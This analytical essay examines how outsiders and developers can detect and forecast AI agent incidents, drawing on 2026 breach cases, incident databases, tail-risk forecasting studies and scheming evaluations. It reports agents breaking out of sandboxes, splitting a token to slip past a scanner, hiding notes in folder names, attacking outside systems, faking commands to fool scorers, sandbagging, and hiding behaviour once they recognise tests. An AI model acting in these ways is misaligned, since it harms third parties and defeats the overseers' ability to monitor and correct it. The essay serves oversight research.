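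Outsiders could use a fixed panel of users to estimate how often sessions with AI agents produce incidents. If 2,000 programmers logged every session, each ran 50 sessions a week, and one session in 10,000 produced an incident, the panel would record about 43 incidents a month, enough to notice if the rate doubled. The researchers would need permission from the programmers and often from their employers, but not from the AI companies. The panel would still miss any lie by an agent that nobody caught.

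The July figures have already entered another database in a misleading form. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, records the news of more than 300 incidents as a single incident. The entry justifies that label partly by citing cyberattacks on real people, which came from a test by the AI Security Institute, not from the observatory's data.

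### When agents reached other people's systems

A company attacked by an AI agent has its own records, so it can learn of the attack without asking the developer. In 2026 several agents reached real systems, mostly during tests or training. The table gives the delay before the public learned of each case. The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Профиль's *"Потеря контроля" над ИИ* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Reuters. The dates for Anthropic's test breaches come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the dates for Canada and Philadelphia come from KSAT's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

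| What happened | When | Who brought it to light | Public | Days until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April | Anthropic | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest |
| Agents tried and apparently failed to break into Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, an outside research lab | 28 September | 123 and 111 |
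| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI then identified its own agents | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 22 July | 3; 9 |
| Claude sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder | 18 July | Anthropic | 9 October | 83 |
| Models by Anthropic and OpenAI ran a hacking campaign against real people during a test | By August | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | August | Under 31, from discovery |

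The public learned fastest about the Hugging Face incident, where the victim noticed the damage. In the other cases with known dates, nobody outside seems to have recognised at the time that an AI system was involved, and the public learned 83 to 123 days later. Five cases are too few for an average, and any average would be too short because the cases that are still secret will have the longest delays.

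Google has also disclosed incidents similar to Anthropic's, and an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on an Australian government health website while looking for data, according to Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow*. On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had used public information on US government websites in unexpected ways, and that it had found no sign of a break-in. The same day, Transluce reported a failed attempt to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office, apparently by OpenAI's agents.

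Outsiders can often establish that someone's AI agent was present, but only the developer can confirm that the agent was theirs. In these cases, Transluce worked roughly as researchers who study methane plumes do, and it had the same trouble identifying the owner. It said that the attempts in Canada resembled earlier activity it had attributed to OpenAI, but it didn't confidently attribute them. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

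Developers don't always know what their own models have done either. According to Профиль, Anthropic began checking its models after OpenAI's disclosure, although its earliest breach dated from April. Știrile ProTV's *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă de sub controlul* reports that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack. But the company did not identify its agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

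The known cases may be a small part of the total. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them undisclosed. That figure is uncertain, and it includes deliberate tests of whether a model would break its rules, so not every incident was a break-in.

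The cases outsiders find are probably also the clumsier ones. Transluce called the attempts in Canada "rudimentary", and an agent that got in and covered its tracks would be much harder to spot. Methane satellites have the opposite bias, because they detect large leaks more easily than small ones.

### Decoys, test accounts and pictures of buildings

Researchers can look for attacks by AI agents without a developer's permission by running a *decoy server*, a computer they connect to the internet only to see who attacks it. Nobody has an honest reason to break into it, so they don't have to separate attacks from normal traffic. They still have to work out whether an intruder is a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent, and they usually can't tell which company's model an agent uses.

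A bigger problem is that decoys cover few of the possible addresses. The older and still common internet address system has about 4 billion. If researchers ran 1,000 decoys and 10,000 agents each probed 1,000 addresses at random, the researchers should expect 2 or 3 visits in total. An agent with a particular target, as at Hugging Face, would not visit the decoys. Several visits would be worth reporting, but researchers could conclude almost nothing from an absence of visits.

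Outsiders can also test a commercial model through the interface customers use. They can put the same questions to every company's model each month and publish the results. This requires less consent than any arrangement with the developer, but still some, because the company can close an account that breaks its terms of use. The company can also change the model or its filters between tests. Outsiders can test only the products on sale.

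Satellite images of AI companies' data centres show buildings going up, cooling equipment on the roofs and new connections to the grid. The research organisation Epoch AI uses such images, together with permits and public statements, to estimate how much electricity each site can draw. Like a methane survey, this kind of observation doesn't need the company's consent, because a building the size of several football pitches is hard to hide.

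Computing power is an input, so measuring it doesn't show whether a model is safe. A site that draws 500 megawatts might be training a dangerous model, testing safeguards on a harmless one, or answering customers' questions, and its roof would look much the same in each case. Overhead images can help show who could be training a very large model, and roughly when. A government that wanted to inspect such projects could use the images to check whether any company had left a site off its list.

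### Models that only the company uses

A company's staff may use a model to write code, run experiments or test other models before the company releases it, and sometimes instead of releasing it. During that time, the model has no customers to post about it, outsiders can't open an account on it, and the staff's contracts normally prevent them from publishing transcripts. Outsiders learn of its misbehaviour only if it affects somebody outside the company or the company discloses it.

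The Hugging Face agents were in an internal evaluation, and one of the models in Anthropic's three breaches was also internal. If those agents had damaged only their developers' computers, there would have been no outside victim to raise the alarm. The observatory's data contain one such case, in which an AI coding tool that Amazon's cloud business used internally decided to delete and rebuild part of a system, causing a 13-hour outage. The public heard about it because it affected a service that other people relied on, and many details are still not public.

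Internal use may also carry the highest stakes. Companies usually deploy their newest models in-house first, close to the code and computers that will produce the models' successors. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who leads CLTR's work on the observatory, told reporters that companies don't necessarily monitor every setting where bad behaviour may appear, especially their internal use of models (reported in Arabic in Arab 48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). He wants companies to report minor incidents and near misses as well as serious ones.

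Legal access is less powerful than it sounds because an inspector can read only what the company recorded. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do. Companies can't contain behaviour they don't detect, even though they moved quickly to restrict their agents after the summer's incidents.

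### Access by permission

The best account of the Hugging Face attack came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI allowed to review what had happened inside its systems. They published their findings in August, about six weeks after the attack. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but METR could see that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, some of the tasks in the evaluation were effectively impossible, and the agents had divided up the work of finding another way to satisfy the evaluation. Some agents tried to interfere with their own scores.

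Satellites can detect a methane leak, but outsiders need the operator's help to learn what caused it. Outsiders also need the developer's help to learn what caused an AI incident, and engineers need to know the cause to prevent the next one.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could watch internal models before any incident and ask for logs that nobody had thought to publish. Auditors would do a narrower job. For example, they could pick agent runs at random and check whether the company had recorded every action. Outsiders would also need a lot of time and computing power, because OpenAI has what Altman called "petabytes of agent activity logs".

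The developer decides which evaluators get access, what they see, how long they stay, and often what they may publish. It also decides whether to invite any evaluators, which distorts the picture of the whole industry. Suppose five of ten developers have good controls over their agents, and only those five invite evaluators. The published reports would all be reassuring and could all be accurate, but they would leave out the other five developers. Aerial methane surveys avoid this problem because they cover careless operators as well as careful ones. A gas company also can't end a survey because the results are embarrassing, whereas a developer can let an evaluator's contract lapse.

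An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason not to annoy that company, so the evaluator's independence is at risk even if nobody behaves badly. Publishing the terms of access would help, including any right the company has to read or change a report before it comes out.

A law can require developers to give access that they could otherwise refuse. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, and examine a model itself if the documents aren't enough. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it's unclear how far it applies to a model that a company uses only in-house. The Loss of Control Observatory wants the British government to take emergency powers to temporarily restrict AI services, and to require companies to monitor and report serious incidents. Even with such powers, a regulator would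 depend on the company for the records.

Tax inspectors compare a firm's accounts with records the firm doesn't control, such as its bank's. An auditor could similarly check an AI developer's incident records against those of the websites and companies that agents have visited, and a regulator could check developers' reports against the press databases. The auditor would have to ask for the developer's records before revealing the outside records, because a developer that saw those first could add any missing incidents to its own.

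## Whether small failures forecast large ones

A regulator that cross-checked developers' records in this way would still learn mostly about small events, because large ones are rare. People who count AI harms and people who watch for early signs both assume that small events help predict large ones.

### Heinrich's 330 accidents

Since 1931, safety managers have relied on the assumption that small failures forecast large ones. That year Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, in which he estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If that ratio held, a factory that halved its accidents would also halve its major injuries, so managers could judge their progress against rare disasters by counting frequent minor accidents.

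Later critics couldn't check Heinrich's figures because nobody could find his files. The broader claim that small failures forecast large ones fits poorly with American workplace data. During the 2010s the rate of recordable injuries in private industry fell by about a fifth, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the rate of deaths at work hardly changed. Some of that fall may come from employers leaving injuries such as sprained wrists out of their records, which is harder to do with deaths. BP's injury rates also improved before the Texas City explosion.

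Reducing small accidents can do little to prevent large ones when the two have different causes. Suppose workers at a site have 300 falls and cuts a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone. They also enter badly ventilated tanks ten times a year, with a 1 in 100 chance of a death each time. Expected deaths are then 0.03 a year from falls and cuts and 0.1 from the tanks. Halving the falls and cuts would halve the accident count but reduce expected deaths by only about 12 per cent, from 0.13 to 0.115.

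The ratio is much more reasonable for a single kind of accident, and later editions of Heinrich's book described the 330 as similar accidents involving the same person. If someone keeps slipping on the same oily staircase, whether he breaks his neck is largely luck, so fewer slips should mean fewer broken necks. The vapour clouds that did not ignite at Texas City were useful warnings in the same way, because they needed only a spark to explode.

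A chatbot that invents a refund policy and an agent that breaks into another company's servers both count as AI incidents, but the first is weak evidence that the second will happen. An agent that bypasses a network restriction to fetch a harmless file is better evidence, since it could use the same route to reach someone's production servers.

### How quickly large events become rare

Even when small and large events share causes, the ratio between them can vary enormously. Suppose AI systems cause 300 events a year of size 1 or more, where 1 might stand for $100,000 of damage, and that larger events become rarer according to a power law:

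events per year of size x or more = 300 × x^(−a)

The exponent a controls how fast the numbers fall. When it is low, the distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme events are far more common than under a bell curve.

| Exponent a | Size 10 or more | Size 100 or more | Size 300 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 a year | 3 a year | once a year |
| 1.5 | 9 or 10 a year | once in 3 years | once in 17 years |
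| 2 | 3 a year | once in 33 years | once in 300 years |

All three rows start from the same 300 events, so a regulator who knew only the count couldn't tell them apart.

The exponent also determines how much of the harm comes from small events. If a is 2, preventing every event between size 1 and size 10 would prevent 90 per cent of the damage. If a is 1, events between 100 and 1,000 do as much damage as those between 1 and 10, although there are only a hundredth as many. A developer could then eliminate the smallest nine-tenths of its incidents and leave most of the expected harm.

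The regulator could estimate a from the record, but only roughly. The usual estimate has a standard error of about a divided by the square root of the number of events. If a is 1.5 and the regulator knows the exact size of all 300 events, the standard error is 0.09, which gives a 95 per cent range of about 1.33 to 1.67. Across that range, the expected frequency of an event of size 300 varies from once in 7 years to once in 46 years.

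The calculation assumes that one power law covers everything from the smallest event to the largest, which statisticians are usually unwilling to assume. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that methods for estimating extremes use only the small part of a sample that is relevant to those extremes. Here that might mean the nine or ten events of size 10 or more. With so few events, the standard error rises to about 0.5, and an event of size 300 could come anywhere from more than once a year to once in about 440 years.

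Waiting for more data would improve the estimate of the exponent a only slowly. Ten years without an event of size 300 would almost rule out an exponent of 1, but ten such years would have a 56 per cent chance of occurring if a were 1.5 and a 97 per cent chance if it were 2. In ten years, developers will also have replaced their models many times.

The estimate also needs the size of each incident, but many records of AI incidents have only *ordinal* scores, which rank events without showing how far apart they are. Of the 698 incidents in the Loss of Control Observatory's first study, 182 scored at least 6 and 30 scored at least 7. Those counts would imply an exponent of about 2.3 if each extra point meant twice as much harm, 1.4 if it meant three times as much, and 0.7 if it meant ten times as much. Nobody can say which multiplier is right, since the score mainly rates the strength of the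 evidence.

The warning levels of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) have the same limitation. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's three breaches and the UK AI Security Institute's test all at Level 2. IST considers the UK test the most concerning, because an agent invented online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code, but the scale cannot show that difference. Developers could make their records much more useful by adding quantities such as the money lost, the number of systems an agent reached and the hours it took to recover.

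### Forecasting from near-failures

A count of failures also leaves out how close the system came to failing the rest of the time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to use that information to forecast the worst behaviour among many thousands of queries from tests on a few hundred.

A language model's answers to the same question vary. A request for a poison recipe might get a refusal on nearly every attempt and useful instructions once in 10,000. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Every test query gets a score this way, even one that never produced a harmful answer during the test.

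The highest of these probabilities rises in a regular way as the number of queries grows. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in a million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the method, it should shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries:

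| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, though not all.

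To test the forecasts, researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. Across four Claude models, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

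The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, and 28 per cent of forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those 28 per cent must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. In many of those misses, the forecast and the actual probability may both have been tiny, so the error would matter little. In a smaller and more realistic test, the method correctly predicted in 75 per cent of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

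The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A developer that tests 1,000 queries before serving a billion needs to forecast for a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they couldn't check without generating the billion queries. They also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Attackers who change their questions in response to refusals would break that assumption, as would customers who find new uses for a model.

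Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models up to 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered once, and to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 attempts. They estimated such small chances with a tenth of the samples or fewer by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and correcting for the difference. With these estimates they could accurately predict the worst harm on queries the model hadn't seen. But innocent rewording of a query could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so a test of one wording is a poor guide to the others.

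Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got much worse forecasts using messages marked as toxic that real users had sent to chatbots. They measured the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, which is a crude indicator of harm. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest chance among 2,050. That forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it covered only about eight times as many messages.

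The method is likely to fail when real use includes a rare kind of query that the test lacks. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, 0.32 per cent of the queries were of an especially effective type. A test set of 44 queries would contain none of them about 87 per cent of the time, while a deployment of 891 would contain at least one about 94 per cent of the time. When the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary queries, however well it fits them. This may also explain why Angell and colleagues did better, if their unseen queries were much like the ones they had measured.

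Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In their main experiments, on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, this cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14 to 60. The method needs a safeguard, because training can otherwise make failures more predictable by making them more common. When they trained one model without the safeguard, the forecast became more accurate, but the highest chance that the model would leak a password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.

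### What OpenAI saw before July

The Hugging Face attack is a chance to test the idea on real events, because OpenAI has published a history of what its agents did in the two months before it. Much of the history concerns Artifactory, an internal store from which the agents could install software.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What staff did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents with tasks they couldn't complete tried to reach outside files through Artifactory, then left notes in it for one another | No response reported |
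| By 26 May | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, one team saw some of the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights in Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic made Artifactory crash | Staff found the break-in, took Artifactory offline and began to block the known routes |
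| 7 July | | Staff resumed the hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents passed notes in the names of folders and reached the internet by another route | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Staff connected the attack to their agents on 20 July |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures the company learned from in a model that could work alone for very long periods. For one task, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It spent about an hour finding a hole in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a password-like token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it later.

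OpenAI stopped internal use of that model and built new tests from its failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that tracks whole sequences of actions and can pause them. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor missed only actions that the company judged minor. This is a good example of learning from small failures. But OpenAI restored access with those protections in one part of its operations, while its hacking tests elsewhere ran without the safeguards of its commercial products. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify this model as the one behind the attack.

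Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

We know about these signs only in hindsight, through an investigation of the attack that followed. To use an alert as a forecast, we would need to know how often similar alerts had led to nothing. If OpenAI's systems produced 200 such alerts for each serious attack, an alert would mean a 0.5 per cent chance of a serious attack. With five alerts for each attack, the chance would be 20 per cent. OpenAI hasn't published the ratio of alerts to attacks, and outside investigators weren't asked to find it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) didn't cover the training incidents in May or whether the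 attack was part of a broader pattern.

The signs in May would have been hard to interpret. A few agents had left notes asking for missing files, and nobody outside had complained. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had already used other people's Hugging Face passwords that month, but there is no indication that anyone noticed at the time.

By early July the case for stopping was much stronger. Agents had taken control of a system that was supposed to help contain them, during the same kind of test that later led to the attack. Even if the chance of something worse was only 0.5 per cent, a pause was worthwhile if an attack would be more than 200 times as bad as the delay. After the crash, staff closed the holes the agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for them. They were passing notes again a day after the tests resumed.

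OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The spreadsheet task on 8 May had been impossible too. Heinrich's condition held unusually well here, since the small failures and the large one all came from agents that kept working on tasks they couldn't finish.

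Yet a simple count of incidents might have given no warning. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant while its severity rose sharply. In the earlier example, this is like having 300 events every year while the exponent falls from 2 to 1.5, so that an event of size 300 goes from once in 300 years to once in 17. OpenAI did find that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on, which would have been a better warning. But it measured both trends only after the attack, with detection methods it had improved in response.

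Outsiders had no chance to make a forecast, because OpenAI disclosed the signs from May and June only after the attack.

### A large failure with no small ones before it

The agents at OpenAI left a trail of small failures partly because they made little effort to hide them from people. A system that could plan further ahead might cause a disaster with no small failures before it. Heinrich's ratio is based on the assumption that luck separates fatal slips from harmless ones. But an AI system with a covert goal would have a reason to behave well until it expected to succeed, because each small failure would give people another chance to catch it.

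More sensitive measurements wouldn't necessarily help. The system might have an extremely low chance of misbehaving on every test query because none of them gave it a real opportunity. Extrapolating from the highest scores, as Jones and colleagues do, would then predict a safe deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum make the general point that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no one can predict the rare scores from the common inputs alone.

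One reply is that AI systems are unlikely to learn concealment all at once, so weaker systems should try and fail to hide their intentions before one succeeds perfectly. The attack on Hugging Face offers some support for this. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7 per cent of the records contained faked commands. The agents wrote openly about this in their reasoning, and in the cases METR saw they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not a human reader. Investigators caught these clumsy attempts, but METR says it can't rule out better ones that it missed.

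Developers also run many copies of a model, and a visible slip by one can expose the others. If 1,200 copies each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a visible slip, the chance that none slipped would be about 6 in a million. But copies of the same model tend to make the same decisions, so their slips wouldn't be independent. If one copy could hold back, most of the others probably could too.

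Whether warnings arrive gradually also depends on how much changes between one model and the next. Earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met the barrier that kept them from posting to GitHub, so anyone extrapolating from their record would have forecast that their successor would not get past it either. When OpenAI let a few of its own staff use the new model under supervision, it found that the model did get past the barrier.

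## Whether tests predict how a model behaves in use

If developers could reliably measure a model's tendency to get past barriers before releasing it, the lack of a measurable outcome would matter much less. People can trust a crash test without waiting for accident statistics, as long as cars that do well in the test also do well on the road. Researchers have only started to check whether AI models that do well in tests also do well in use.

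### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's *capability* is what it can do, and its *propensity* is what it tends to do. A model may be able to write an excellent phishing email and still refuse nearly every request for one.

Capability and propensity have to be measured in almost opposite ways. To measure capability, evaluators give the model good tools, clear instructions and many attempts, because a single success shows that it can do the task. To measure propensity, they have to interfere as little as possible. If testers spend a week adjusting a story to provoke a model, and it then blackmails someone in 1 of 100 trials, they have proved that it can. But the 1 per cent applies only to their story, and the rate among ordinary users could be a million times lower.

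A regulator can learn a good deal about misuse from capability tests, because the attacker supplies the bad intention. The tests are much less informative about whether an agent will break rules on its own initiative, because almost any agent that can do useful work can also exceed its instructions.

### Criticisms of scheming tests

A typical scheming test puts the model in an invented job and gives it a reason to hide something. In one test, the model records readings that exceed a limit, and the testers see whether it falsifies the log to avoid a penalty. In another, it takes a quiz after learning that a high score will stop its developer from deploying it, and the testers see whether it gets answers wrong on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*.

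Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who set up the Loss of Control Observatory, collected five criticisms of such experiments, some of them from the people who ran the experiments:

- A model that realises it is in a test may hide its real behaviour or abilities.
- The scenarios may be too simple to resemble real work, or may push the model towards bad behaviour, for example by getting it to play an evil AI.
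- Many experiments have produced anecdotes without testing a hypothesis.
- They may show only that a model can scheme when somebody prompts it to, which is a capability.
- They can't establish how often models scheme in real use, or whether the rate is changing.

Some tests are more open to these criticisms than others. The log test gives the model a goal and strongly pushes it to pursue it, so a falsified log is weak evidence of a tendency. The quiz sets no explicit goal, so sandbagging there is better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues still think the experiments point to worrying behaviour. Their collection of screenshots avoids the artificial scenarios, but it can't show how often models behave this way either.

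### Models that recognise tests

The first criticism has become the most serious. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, published a paper on training models not to scheme, using scenarios that included the log and the quiz. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote "This looks like a test of alignment" in its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that such thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. Misbehaviour may therefore fall after training only because the model has become better at spotting tests, which is Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem.

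In March 2026 OpenAI traced this *evaluation awareness* through o3's training. Before any safety training, OpenAI had rewarded the model for solving hard tasks. During part of that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 reasoned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no such tests. OpenAI found that *metagaming*, a broader term for reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor the work, rose in ordinary tests of ability too.

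Later training had opposite effects in the two scenarios. In the log test, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 per cent late in the first stage to 0.7 per cent in the released model, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest or learned to stop writing about the grader. In the quiz, misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent and metagaming from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent.

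Evaluators rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which is getting harder to interpret. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it thought was checking its work, and researchers found these only after a lot of manual reading. Training a model not to write such things could teach it to leave them out of its written reasoning while still thinking them.

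Most tests are also easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Often a test was recognisable by its format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

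Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't always convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told this still put the chance of a test at 15 to 55 per cent. The paper argues that some bad behaviour in tests may come from models trying to give researchers what they seem to want. So evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is.

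*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states this problem formally. If every test contains some sign that it is a test, a model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only when it detects such a sign will produce the same results, however many tests there are. Any regular difference between tests and real use can serve as the sign, even if it isn't conclusive. The paper also distinguishes models that change their behaviour to serve a different aim from models that merely react to unfamiliar inputs, but test results alone don't show which kind a developer has.

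According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside organisation declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

In a more hopeful approach, the UK's AI Security Institute compared its tests with records of its own staff using Anthropic's coding tool (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). This lets evaluators tell whether a model suspects it is being tested because of the task or because of the artificial surroundings. If a strange task makes a model suspicious, the same task would do so in real use, so the test is still a fair guide. Evaluators need to remove the suspicion that comes from the surroundings.

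### From a test score to a rate in use

Suppose evaluation awareness weren't a problem. A test score would still not be a forecast, because it leaves out how often the situation comes up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes a simple conversion:

rate in use = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of such requests

The table applies this to Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, an older model. The refusal rates come from a benchmark, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

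| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the last column varies by a factor of about 800. (The paper's figures of 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content don't follow from its formula and put the two in the wrong order.) The conversion improves on a bare score, but it doesn't measure severity. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

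A bigger weakness is the assumption that a model fails on real requests as often as on benchmark requests. OpenAI's data suggest that it often doesn't. One of the company's regular tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real requests that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the test's requests for help with non-violent crime, so the formula would forecast no failures in use, however common such requests were. In use, the model gave such help about 11 times in 100,000 responses. All four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test's extremism requests, yet their failure rate in use went from 0.1 per 100,000 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

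The test was a poor guide even to whether failures in use were rising or falling. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6 to 3.9 per cent on the test but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 in use. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, and Challenging Prompts gave the right direction in 7. Three of the six misses were for extremism, where the test score stayed at zero and so couldn't show a change.

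### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid both problems by testing the model on ordinary conversations. They took a random sample of conversations people had with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. A language model then graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share it flagged is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, the same grader grades real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two figures.

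The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The sample left out business customers, outside software that uses the models, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data.

The replayed conversations look much less like tests. GPT-5.2 judged them to be tests about as often as it did real conversations, and on all three of the study's measures of test awareness, the results for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

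Here are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses, beside what the researchers would have predicted by assuming that the new model would behave like the last one.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Previous model's rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of its tools | 198 | 65 | 207 |
| Helping with violent crime | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 25 | 18 | 39 |
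| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 127 | 268 | 322 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row correctly predicted an increase in lying about tools, which had tripled. The worst forecast, in the last row, was 21 times too low. Assuming no change would have been only about three times too low. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, but 12 of the 20 were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

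Overall, the replays did no better than assuming no change. They were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the replays were closer in 8. That is encouraging, since developers mostly want warning of changes, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

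Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the system that produced the replays and the real product. When they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, the resulting rates should have matched its real ones, but often didn't. They estimate that without that mismatch the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, and they say they have since fixed what they think was the main cause. A model may also have no single rate of misbehaviour to predict. For a typical behaviour, one model's rate varied more from week to week than the rate changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its products during those weeks.

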